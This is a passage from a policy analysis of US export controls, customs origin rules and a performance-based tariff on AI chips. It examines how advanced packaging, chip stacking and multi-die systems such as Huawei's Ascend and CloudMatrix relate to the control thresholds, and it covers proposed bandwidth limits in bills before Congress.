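In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS presumed that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D accelerators depended on US software, technology or equipment, and that someone had broken US law in designing or making them. Anyone who bought or used the chips without BIS's permission therefore risked a penalty. That risk may deter a bank in Singapore or a cloud company in Europe, but it has much less effect on a Chinese buyer with no business abroad.

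### Designing out American technology

Companies can try to avoid these rules by removing the US technology. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, which William Reinsch wrote two years after the October 2022 controls, distinguishes two approaches. "Designing out" means buying the same kind of tool or part from a non-US source. "Designing around" means developing a different technology that makes the American one unnecessary.

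Most of Reinsch's packaging examples are of designing around, in which firms used packaging to get more out of the chips they could make. Huawei and its chip-design arm HiSilicon began exploring stacked chips in 2022. The memory maker YMTC made a leading storage chip by bonding layers directly to each other, and a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip, the Jasminer X4, joins logic to memory in a similar way. Packaging helps with a shortage of advanced lithography machines, but it doesn't put the resulting package outside the EAR. YMTC's chip, for example, would be subject to US law for some buyers if one essential machine on its production line were the direct product of listed US technology.

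Designing out US technology is therefore close to all or nothing in legal terms. In the example, the company would need a non-US tester and bonding machine in Malaysia, and would have to check that neither was based on listed US technology. This is feasible, since Japanese, Dutch and Singaporean firms make such equipment. To remove the remaining doubt, the company would also need a processor die from a fab without American tools, and no such fab is known to make 5 nm chips. Replacing nine out of ten American machines would not change the package's legal status, though it would make the factory less vulnerable if the US government cut off supplies and servicing.

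That second benefit may be the main one, because losing spare parts would hurt a Chinese factory that sells to Chinese customers far more than US jurisdiction over its products would. Reinsch thought that the controls had held China back in the short term, but he expected the long-term damage to US toolmakers, and to the research their sales fund, to harm US security more than the controls helped it. That prediction is hard to test, because Chinese policy favoured domestic tools before 2022 and Reinsch agrees that the controls only accelerated that policy.

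### What customs offices ask

Customs law has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. An importer has to declare one country of origin even if four countries contributed, and each customs authority has its own test for choosing it.

To determine origin, US Customs and Border Protection looks for the last "substantial transformation", a step that turns the inputs into a new article with a different name, character or use. Its rulings have generally treated chip assembly as such a step. A die can't be mounted on an ordinary circuit board until it is packaged. In *Texas Instruments v. United States* (1982), a customs appeals court took a similar view of a plant in Taiwan that turned silicon slices, lead frames and gold wire into packaged circuits.

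Under this approach, the example package originates in Malaysia. Joining several dies and memory stacks on an interposer is more demanding than 1980s packaging, which strengthens this conclusion. The best argument against it is *Energizer Battery v. United States* (2016), in which the Court of International Trade held that assembling about 50 flashlight parts in Vermont did not transform them, partly because each part had only one intended use from the start. A processor die designed for one package also has only one intended use, so if customs followed that reasoning, the origin would probably be Taiwan.

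Under the assembly test, the Chinese input/output die has no effect on the duty, but moving assembly to another country can change the origin of the whole product. If the designer had the package assembled in Suzhou, US customs would probably treat it as Chinese. The importer could then owe the extra US duty on Chinese semiconductors, which rose to 50% in January 2025, even though the package's most important die came from Taiwan.

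Chinese customs rules determine origin mainly by whether processing moved the product into a different four-digit tariff heading. Blank doped silicon wafers fall under heading 3818. Once a fab has formed circuits on them, they move to 8542 and stay there as bare dies and packaged chips.

In an urgent notice on 11 April 2025, the China Semiconductor Industry Association advised importers to declare the location of the wafer fab as the origin of an integrated circuit, whether or not the chip was packaged. The association is a trade body, but it cited the customs authority's rules. On the same day, China announced that it would raise its duty on US goods to 125%. Under the association's reading, a Qualcomm or AMD chip made by TSMC in Taiwan was exempt from the duty, while a chip from an Intel or Texas Instruments fab in the United States was not, even if the company had packaged it in Malaysia.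 China and the United States cut their duties sharply a month later, but the origin test did not depend on the rate.

The notice works well for a chip with one die. For the example package, it points to Taiwan, China and South Korea, because each die became an integrated circuit in a different country, and it has no rule for choosing among them. Taiwan is the most sensible answer because the processor die gives the product its function. However, memory accounts for most of the cost of the parts, so an importer could make a case for South Korea.

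At the April 2025 rate, the duty on a $10,000 package would have been $12,500 if its input/output die had come from a fab in Texas and Chinese customs had decided that this die determined the package's origin. That risk would have given designers good reason to avoid US-made dies of any kind, which was perhaps one purpose of the duty.

The country of origin could also depend on whether the company ships the packaged chip alone or mounted on a board. Accelerators often come on a small circuit board with power components, and customs may classify such a module as a computer part under heading 8473. Mounting the package on the board would then change its four-digit heading. If the mounting took place in Malaysia, the module could be Malaysian even though the package alone would be Taiwanese.

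**European Union.** The Union Customs Code assigns origin to the country of the last substantial, economically justified processing that makes a new product or represents an important stage of manufacture. The EU has interpreted this rule in two different ways for chips. A 1989 regulation set an integrated circuit's origin as the place of diffusion, the step in which a fab adds impurities to the silicon to form the circuit. This encouraged foreign companies to build fabs in Europe, since packaging chips there was no longer enough to make them European.

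The product rules under the EU's present customs code, in force since 2016, appear to have moved away from the earlier approach. Under them, the "assembly of semiconductor products", which covers packaging dies or mounting them on a common base, can confer origin. On that basis the example package is Malaysian. If assembly were not enough in a particular case, a fallback rule would assign origin to the country that supplied the largest share of the materials by value, which would be South Korea because of the memory. An importer who needs certainty can ask an EU country's customs office for a binding decision on origin.

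| Test | Step that decides | Origin of the example package |
|---|---|---|
| US substantial transformation | Usually assembly | Malaysia |
| Chinese association's notice | Wafer fabrication | Probably Taiwan; China or South Korea arguable |
| EU regulation of 1989 | Diffusion | The same problem as in China |
| Current EU rules | Assembly, it seems | Malaysia |

None of these answers changes the package's status under the EAR. An exporter can truthfully write "Malaysia" on the customs form for Rotterdam and "Taiwan" on the one for Shanghai, and still need a US licence for the shipment to Shanghai. A certificate of Malaysian origin also does not help to show that a chip is free of US technology, though a supplier may offer it as evidence.

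### A tariff defined by computing performance

The United States brought the two systems together in January 2026. On 14 January President Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips, and on products containing them, under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows import restrictions for national security. The proclamation identifies the chips by TPP and total memory bandwidth instead of by country or brand. A chip is covered if it lies within both ranges in either row:

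| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Product within the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14,000, below 17,500 | Above 4,500, below 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Above 20,000, below 21,100 | Above 5,800, below 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The proclamation's ranges are so narrow that they effectively single out the two chips Trump had cleared for sale to China for a 25% fee. BIS's January export policy routes these chips through the United States, so they arrive from Asia as imports and the government collects the fee as an import duty. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the fee is charged on import. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the usual refund of duty on imported goods that are re-exported.

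Chips for use in US data centres are exempt from the duty, as are those for several other domestic purposes, including research, repairs and government use. An importer therefore pays no duty on an H200 bound for a Texas data centre but 25% on an identical one bound for Shenzhen, which is $7,500 if the customs value is $30,000. Under the proclamation, the Commerce Secretary was to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026 so that the president could decide whether to change the duty.

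Using TPP to set a duty changes the incentives because the duty applies only within ranges that have a top as well as a bottom. A designer can avoid a 3A090 threshold only by making the chip weaker, but can avoid the duty by making it either weaker or stronger. The B200 is above both ranges, so the proclamation imposes no duty on it. The H100 has the same processor as the H200 but slower memory, which puts it below the bandwidth range. AMD's MI300X has the same computing performance as the MI325X, but its memory bandwidth of about 5,300 gigabytes a second also puts it outside the range. For the H100 and MI300X, the memory stacks, which usually come from South Korea, determine whether a US duty applies to an accelerator with a processor from Taiwan.

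A small change to either chip would be enough to avoid the duty. Slowing the H200's memory by a little over 6% would take its bandwidth below 4,500 GB/s. Enabling only 290 of the MI325X's 304 compute units would give it a TPP of about 19,950, in the gap between the two TPP ranges. Either change would reduce performance by a much smaller percentage than the duty would add to the chip's cost. However, the 50% condition in the January export policy makes slowing the H200 less useful, because BIS might treat the slower version as a separate product with no US sales.

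A broad definition of "integrated circuit" that adds up the TPP of several dies brings more products under 3A090's export threshold, but it can exempt products from a tariff that has an upper TPP limit. If customs added up the TPP of eight H200s on one baseboard, as CSET's reading of the export rules would suggest, the product would be far above the tariff's range and owe no duty. The tariff only works if customs measures each accelerator separately, so customs and BIS may need to interpret "integrated circuit" differently.

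Whether a chip falls within either range also depends on when it is measured. A processor die that arrives in Arizona for packaging has no memory attached, so its memory bandwidth is arguably zero. That would put it outside both ranges even if the finished accelerator would be inside. This gives companies a modest reason to package chips in the United States, which the administration may well have welcomed.

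The importer of the four-country package owes no duty under the proclamation, because the package's TPP of 6,000 is below both ranges, but would still have to know that figure to show that no duty is due. Customs officers can't determine TPP or memory bandwidth by inspecting a package, so they would have to rely on datasheets and the importer's declaration, much as foundries once relied on what designers told them.

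An importer can challenge a duty in the Court of International Trade. Exporters have much less access to the courts, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual judicial review. The first court to decide how to add up the TPP of several dies may therefore do so in a case about customs duties.

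## How far packaging can make up for older or smaller dies

Chinese chip designers need a US licence to have TSMC make their most advanced dies, but they can put more of the available dies into one package or link more packages together. CSIS concluded that systems built from chiplets can perform like those with leading-edge chips without the manufacturing technology such chips require. However, joining dies takes energy and time and lowers yield, and each extra processor needs memory that China has trouble obtaining. If designers could get this performance at a reasonable cost, a limit on the performance of one chip would matter much less, because a buyer could make up the difference with quantity.

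### What joining dies costs

Sending a bit takes more energy the further it travels. The values below are typical published figures in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but individual designs vary widely.

| Link | Energy per bit (picojoules) | Power to move 1 terabyte a second (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Between neighbouring dies in a package | 0.5 | 4 |
| Between packages on a board | 5 | 40 |
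| Between racks, over optical fibre | 20 | 160 |

The energy used to move data is a small problem inside a package but a large one between racks, where moving one terabyte a second takes nearly half as much power as an H100 card uses.

Assembly losses increase with the number of parts in a package. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of packages with two processor dies and eight memory stacks will work, but only 82% of packages with twice as many parts will.

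Stacking makes cooling harder. A processor die that gives off 600 watts over 800 square millimetres produces 0.75 watts per square millimetre. Putting an identical die on top doubles that figure, because the surface touching the cooler stays the same size. Heat from the lower die also has to pass through the upper one, so the maker usually has to run both dies more slowly. Memory tolerates heat less well than logic. Above about 85°C, ordinary memory has to refresh its contents roughly twice as often, which uses power and interrupts reading.

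Dies also lose time waiting for each other. The H20 in the earlier example needs 17.5 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model and produce one token. Eight H20s sharing the model would each read an eighth of it in 2.2 milliseconds. But a model of this size typically has 80 layers, and the chips have to exchange partial results about twice per layer, or 160 times per token. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 1.6 milliseconds, and eight chips are only about 4.6 times as fast as one. At 2 microseconds per exchange, they would be seven times as fast. These delays matter less for training and long prompts, because each chip does more arithmetic between exchanges.

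### Three 7 nm dies against one 5 nm die

A package would need three Nvidia A100 dies to match the speed of one newer H100 die. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, lists the 7 nm A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 250 watts, and the 5 nm-class H100 at 756 trillion and 350 watts. (These H100 figures are for the plug-in card, which is slower than the version in the earlier tables.) The H100 is 2.42 times as fast, so each of the three A100 dies would run at 81% of its full speed.

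| | Three 7 nm dies | One 5 nm-class die |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 756 | 756 |
| TPP | 12,100 | 12,100 |
| Logic area (mm²) | 2,478 | 814 |
| PD | 4.9 | 14.9 |
| Power, before links between dies (watts) | 490 to 610 | 350 |

The higher power figure assumes the maker switches off a fifth of each die. The lower one assumes every circuit runs at 81% of full speed and at 10% lower voltage. Links carrying 2 terabytes a second between the dies would add only about 8 watts inside a package, or 80 watts if the dies sat in separate packages on a board. Most of the extra power therefore comes from the older transistors. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply could do 57% to 71% as much computing with the older dies.

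Silicon is the larger expense. At the relative wafer prices in *Defying Moore*, the three older dies cost about 2.4 times as much as the newer one, before any losses in assembly. Poor foundry yields would widen that gap.

This package is easy to classify under the export rules. Each die alone has a TPP of about 4,030 and would fall under 3A090.b, but BIS adds the dies' TPPs together, which puts the package in 3A090.a. Packaging helps only a company that can get the dies without a licence, either from a domestic foundry or by deceiving a foreign one.

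### Huawei's two-die accelerators

Huawei's Ascend 910C is close to a real example of this comparison. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's system, the package holds two identical compute dies that share eight memory stacks. TrendForce cites reports that each die has its own silicon interposer and that an ordinary organic substrate connects the two. This design is simpler to make than one large interposer, but it allows fewer wires between the dies.

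According to the same reports, the 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 12,800, or 81% of an H100's, but it uses about 1,330 square millimetres of logic, compared with the H100's 814. Its PD is about 9.6, half the H100's. That is still well above the 6.0 of the A100, which also has 7 nm transistors, because Huawei's design uses more of its area for AI arithmetic.

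The 910C is weak evidence of what China can make by itself, because most of its dies came from TSMC through Sophgo. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reported that every 910B and 910C that outside investigators had examined contained TSMC dies.

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is expected to rely much more on SMIC. Its package has two AI dies and two input/output dies, according to *Ascend 910*, an online reference page on the chip family. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each AI die is about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 for the 910C's, and thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. If we assume for illustration that SMIC's process has three defects per 1,000 square millimetres, about 14% of the larger dies would have no defects, compared with 30% of the smaller ones.

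The smaller dies reduce performance. Huawei says the 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a TPP of 8,000, which is 37% below the 910C. Unlike the 910C, the 950 supports 4-bit numbers, and Huawei says its links to other chips are 2.5 times as fast. It comes in two versions with different memory. The 950PR, for processing prompts, reads 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT, for generating answers, reads 4 terabytes a second. These figures are Huawei's specifications, not independent measurements.

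### Linking 384 accelerators

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 GPUs in one rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Compute dies | 768 | 144 |
| 16-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 300 | 180 |
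| Power (kilowatts) | 560 | 137 |

The computing figures are theoretical peaks, and the power figures are based on estimates by Patel and colleagues and in heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. On these numbers, Huawei's system has 1.7 times the peak performance of Nvidia's but uses 4.1 times the power, so each operation takes about 2.5 times as much energy.

The links account for only part of that. CloudMatrix has 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. At 4 to 7 watts each, a plausible range for this type, they would draw 28 to 48 kilowatts, or 5% to 9% of the total. The switches also need power, but most of the difference probably comes from the chips.

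Huawei's engineers report that sending data between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. If so, software can treat the 384 chips almost as one machine. But the system's many optical parts create other problems. Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia announced a 256-GPU optical system in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

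The comparison also depends on the number format. heise online lists the Nvidia rack at 1,440 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, but that datasheet figure assumes sparsity, and the dense rate is 720 quadrillion. The 910C has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it would have to do the same work at 8 bits. Huawei's system would then reach about 600 quadrillion operations a second, if the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and would lose its lead despite having more than five times as many accelerators.

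Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon but has plenty of electricity, and the costs support them. Nvidia racks would need about 230 kilowatts to match CloudMatrix's 16-bit performance, roughly 330 kilowatts less than Huawei's system uses. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $230,000 a year, a small fraction of the price of 384 accelerators. The additional dies and memory are much harder to obtain than the electricity.

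### What a teardown found in SMIC's newest process

The best physical evidence on China's domestic dies comes from Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+3 process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis cut the chip open and measured its circuits under an electron microscope. SemiAnalysis did the same with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a refined version of TSMC's 7 nm process.

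SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, about 5% more than the 107.7 million calculated for TSMC's N6. SMIC reached that density without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technology for printing the finest patterns, which Chinese firms cannot buy. It prints a single layer of wiring in several passes (multi-patterning). The teardown suggests that SMIC uses quadruple patterning on the finest layer, while N6 needs only double patterning. Each additional pass takes time and leaves more room for misalignment.

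ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) reports an interview in which Xie Zhifeng, a SMIC co-founder, argued that a system's performance matters more than the name of its node, but acknowledged that multi-patterning is slower and considerably more expensive. Teardowns cannot show how much more expensive multi-patterning is, because they examine chips that worked and do not reveal how many failed.

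High density has not brought comparable efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. That is more than five times the work per watt, although some of the difference comes from Apple's design and its newer TSMC process. The test measured phone cores, so the results do not directly predict the efficiency of an Ascend accelerator.

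Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's density limit with LogicFolding, which splits one circuit across dies bonded face to face. This shortens the wires and fits more transistors into the same footprint. Huawei aims to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre of package footprint by 2031. Counting the same way, Ahmad and Wagner got 460 million for AMD's MI450X in 2026. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with LogicFolding in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship stacked logic on a much denser process. Under export controls, BIS counts the area of both layers, so folding a circuit would not by itself raise its performance density.

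### Whether better design can replace a newer process

*Defying Moore* examines whether a specialised 12 nm chip can match Nvidia's 7 nm and 5 nm chips. Better dies would reduce the number a package needs.

The study first estimates how much an AI chip gains from newer transistors alone. It sorts a program's running time into work that waits for memory, work that depends on arithmetic speed, and work that depends on delays within the chip. The overall speedup is:

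1 ÷ (memory share ÷ memory speedup + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic speedup + delay share ÷ delay speedup)

In the study's main case for language models, arithmetic takes 64% of the time, memory 26% and delays 10%. Moving three manufacturing generations, from 12 nm to 3 nm, makes arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast and, on the study's middle assumption, shortens delays by a factor of about 2.6, but it leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. The program therefore runs only about 2.9 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039)), mainly because memory does not improve.

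That figure depends heavily on the program. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and the other two took 5% each, the same formula would give a speedup of about 7.6. Newer transistors therefore matter much more to a developer whose software keeps the arithmetic circuits busy.

The study then simulates a chip called Galileo, which drops some general-purpose circuits that a GPU needs and moves data more economically. It has two versions, both at 12 nm:

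| Simulated chip | Compared with | Area (mm²) | TPP | PD | Speed in inference | Speed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | A100 | 498 | 5,180 | 10.4 | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |
| G5 | H100 | 830 | 9,440 | 11.4 | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

Nobody has built Galileo, so the study compares a simulation of it with published and measured results from real Nvidia hardware, whose performance is limited by imperfect software. The averages cover six standard tests, most of them for tasks such as recognising images or speech. On BERT, the only language model among the six, the G5 trained more slowly than the H100. The G5 has just 32 gigabytes of memory, so a 70-gigabyte model would need at least three G5s. The study covers only work on one chip and leaves out the overhead of spreading a model over many.

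Nvidia could also use some of the same ideas on a newer process, so specialisation helps a company that lacks advanced manufacturing but does not necessarily close the gap with one that has it. Still, the study undermines the assumption that 12 nm chips are harmless. The export thresholds do not exempt chips for being made at 12 nm, and both Galileo chips would fall under 3A090.a. A Chinese company would need a licence to have TSMC make them but not to have SMIC do so.

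### Stacking 14 nm logic with memory

In late 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor association, proposed addressing the memory problem more directly by bonding 14 nm logic to 18 nm memory. According to press reports, Wei claimed this could deliver 120 trillion operations a second at about 60 watts and rival Nvidia's 4 nm GPUs.

If those are 16-bit operations, the efficiency would be 2 trillion operations a second per watt, close to the H100 card's 2.2. Matching the card's speed would take more than six such devices. The physical idea is sound, because memory directly above the logic can have far more connections to it than memory beside it, and each bit travels a much shorter distance. But the claim has only been announced, and no finished chip has been independently tested.

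Limited capacity is one obstacle to bonding memory to logic. Ahmad and Wagner put the density of recent memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, at about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, one layer covering an 800-square-millimetre die would hold about 30 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80. More layers would add capacity but make cooling harder. The Jasminer X4 mining chip shows that Chinese firms can sell products with memory bonded to logic, but not that the approach works for AI, because the chip was built for a kind of mining that needs fast memory and little arithmetic.

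### Memory, tools and packaging plants

Every accelerator package needs memory, and Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's output. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

| Chip | Units | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
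| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these estimates, half the chips use no HBM, and about two-thirds of the rest use foreign HBM. Even the estimated Chinese share may be too high. In *China's memory giants have a record year*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer.

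The shortage also affects Huawei's customers. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory, and that its next flagship will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix stacks. A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, so eight stacks would cost about $32,000.

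Expensive memory weakens the case for using cheaper chips in larger numbers. Epoch AI assumed that the 950DT costs about $20,000, which would give it the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites Reuters for an indicated price above $37,000. At $37,000, the 950DT has about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar.

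ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* identifies different bottlenecks in the memory dies, the base die and the packaging that joins them, and China's memory industry has to solve them all at once. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported that technical barriers and requirements to use local suppliers were delaying CXMT's mass production. Huawei plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of current Korean products, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), but the design will not relieve the shortage until someone can manufacture it in volume.

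US equipment controls add to the difficulty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that restricted HBM in December 2024 also covered more chipmaking tools, including some for etching and deposition. Packagers also use etching and deposition to make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in a memory stack. BIS treats a memory die with more than 3,000 of these vias as an advanced-node circuit, which restricts supplies to the plant that makes it. Side-by-side packaging is less exposed to these controls because an interposer's wiring is coarse enough for older lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Chinese firms are developing or already shipping tools for HBM assembly, but that these late production steps could still limit supply.

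Packaging capacity is growing quickly. Li (2026), in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*, sees packaging and testing becoming the new bottleneck. JCET, a large Chinese contract chip packaging and testing company, plans a $1.15 billion plant in Shanghai (Shen, 2026, *China's JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*). SJ Semiconductor has started building a roughly $1.5 billion plant there for stacked chips (Li, 2026, *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*). Both announcements are from mid-2026, so the plants cannot have added much capacity yet.

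Some of the know-how came from the United States before packaging seemed important. When Tongfu's affiliates bought AMD's two packaging plants, in Suzhou and Penang, in 2016, AMD gave the joint ventures a permanent, irrevocable, royalty-free licence to its packaging technology. According to Wilcox, the licence limits the technology to those plants but lets them use it for any customer. China's main state chip fund supplied roughly three-quarters of the purchase money, and the US committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale.

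A Tongfu filing names Huawei's HiSilicon as an important customer. Wilcox found no public record that Tongfu has used AMD's technology for anyone other than AMD, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips. The licence covers basic processes that advanced packaging builds on. TSMC, not Tongfu, packages AMD's MI300X, so the 2016 transfer probably gave Tongfu a better starting point rather than a complete method for making such accelerators. BIS can restrict new equipment and later versions of the technology, but it cannot take back what engineers have learned from using the existing technology for ten years.

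### Whether packaging has made the lines obsolete

An accelerator that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and a Chinese firm packages can exceed every threshold in 3A090 and still reach a customer in Shanghai, because nobody exports it. US rules can only restrict the chip's foreign inputs, such as tools, memory and dies, or threaten penalties against its users. Changing the TPP or PD limit would not affect it, so critics are wrong to cite Huawei's Ascend chips as proof that the thresholds are too loose. A threshold is too loose when an export that matters falls below it, as the H20 did in 2023.

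The evidence that packaging has overtaken the control thresholds comes mainly from whole systems. CloudMatrix exceeds Nvidia's rack in 16-bit performance, although each of its accelerators has about a third of the performance of Nvidia's. Folded logic and bonded memory could further weaken the link between a process node and a finished product. Xie is right that customers care about the system and not the node, and neither TPP nor PD measures a system.

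The opposing argument is about quantity. Epoch AI converts each company's output into H100 equivalents using TPP, the same measure the export rules use. It estimates 880,000 for Huawei in 2026 and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at under 4% of Nvidia's. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. By then, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, or about 99 times as much computing in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

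Nvidia is also using packaging to improve its chips. TSMC plans packages of 14 times the reticle limit by 2028, up from 5.5 times in 2026, and Nvidia can fill them with denser dies. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, but the 970's process will probably be only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them. Because both companies can use packaging, it can help Huawei reach a given level of performance without narrowing Nvidia's lead.

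Epoch AI's estimates depend on guesses about smuggling and factory yields that no one outside the companies can check, but Chinese demand for Nvidia hardware supports the same conclusion. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200s. If packaging had closed the gap, Chinese companies would have had less reason to want H200s or pay black-market prices for Nvidia's racks.

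The second position is stronger for China as a whole than for any one developer. A Chinese company that received 100,000 H100s' worth of Ascends, about a ninth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, could train a very large model, and the extra electricity would probably not stop it. Everyone else who wanted chips would face the shortage, including companies trying to serve such a model to hundreds of millions of users. Similarly, Ahmad and Wagner do not think China's technology is closing the gap with the leading foundries, but they expect its chips to matter strategically once they are good enough for phones, inference and security-sensitive work.

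## Alternatives to thresholds on a single chip

TPP and PD are both based on the processing performance of a single chip. Bills in Congress would add criteria for a chip's memory and its links to other chips, and researchers have proposed limits on its internal layout. BIS already supplements the thresholds by adding up the chips in a data centre and checking who designed, packaged and bought them.

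### Bandwidth limits in bills before Congress

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. In the text published by the Senate Banking Committee, it repeats the 3A090 thresholds and adds three tests. A chip that meets any one of them is covered, whatever its TPP:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more
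- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 or more
- a sum of the two of 1,700 or more

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* points out that these tests would cover Nvidia's H20, which the Trump administration had decided to allow. The H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second is nearly three times the limit.

The industry objected mostly to the licensing rules. In a September letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) called the act's requirements "impossible to comply with as a practical matter", because BIS would have to presume denial whenever a company could not make the required certification. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill, but the US House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) uses the same bandwidth figures. That bill would require a licence for every covered chip sold to a Chinese company and give Congress 30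 days to block each licence.

Bandwidth is fairly easy to check. Makers advertise it, and anyone who opens a package can count the memory stacks. It would also cover many of the packages that 3A090 now misses, in which a weak processor sits beside a lot of fast memory. How many stacks such a package could hold depends on their generation:

| Memory beside a weak processor | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Result under the bills |
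|---|---|---|
| Three HBM2E stacks | 1,383 | Outside, if links carry less than 317 |
| Four HBM2E stacks | 1,844 | Covered |
| One HBM3 stack | 819 | Outside, if links carry less than 881 |
| Two HBM3 stacks | 1,638 | Covered |
| One HBM4 stack | about 2,000 | Covered |

A buyer could still import the memory itself one HBM3 stack at a time, though each stack would need its own processor and package. Buyers who want to run models would lose more. A chip with 1,399 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth needs 50 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model, so it produces at most 20 tokens a second for one user, compared with 57 for the H20.

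The bills take their definitions of TPP and PD from 3A090 but do not define memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Suppose a chip has 1,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and links that carry 400 in each direction. The sum is 1,800 if both directions count and 1,400 if only one does, so whether the chip is covered could depend on how its links are counted. The bills also do not say whether a link between two dies in the same package is "interconnect". BIS's January 2026 licensing policy excludes such links, and Congress could avoid another dispute like the one over Biren's BR100 by copying that definition.

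Bandwidth limits can also catch products that have little to do with AI. AMD's recent server CPUs read ordinary memory at 614 gigabytes a second, and their connections to other devices carry about 1,000 more, counting both directions. The total is just under the combined limit of 1,700. AMD has announced a successor that reads memory at 1,600, which would exceed the separate limit on memory bandwidth. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a revised version of AI OVERWATCH, excludes CPUs but not network switches. A large data-centre switch chip moves 6,400 gigabytes a second each way and does no AI arithmetic, but the bill might cover it if its packet-handling circuits count as "digital processing units".

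The June 2026 amendment also creates a class of "restricted" chips that BIS could not license for China at all. A data-centre chip would be restricted if it had:

- a TPP of 21,000 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a PD of 21 or more
- a first marketing date after 1 January 2026, and a TPP and PD above the ordinary thresholds

These tests would make it harder to sell part of a two-die product. One die from a B200 has a TPP of about 18,000, which is below the 21,000 threshold. If its area is about 800 square millimetres, its PD is about 22.5, so the PD test would still restrict it, but not the H200, which has a PD of 19.4. The date test would also cover the single die if Nvidia sold it as a new product. Oddly, though, the date test would let BIS license an H200 with a TPP of 15,800 but not a new chip with a TPP of 5,000.

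### Limits on cache and arithmetic arrays

An architectural limit would apply to a chip's internal design, most obviously the size of the arrays that multiply matrices or the amount of memory on the chip. Ning and Wentzlaff are the main advocates of such limits and, based on their models, favour combining them with TPP.

An array is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. In a simple design with 128 rows and 128 columns, 256 numbers enter in each clock cycle and the array performs 16,384 multiplications, or 64 for each number. A 16-by-16 array takes in 32 numbers and performs 256 multiplications, or eight for each. A chip with enough 16-by-16 arrays can have the same TPP as one with 128-by-128 arrays, but it has to fetch eight times as much data from its own memory. The extra fetching takes energy and space, so a cap on array size would make AI chips less efficient without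 limiting their peak speed.
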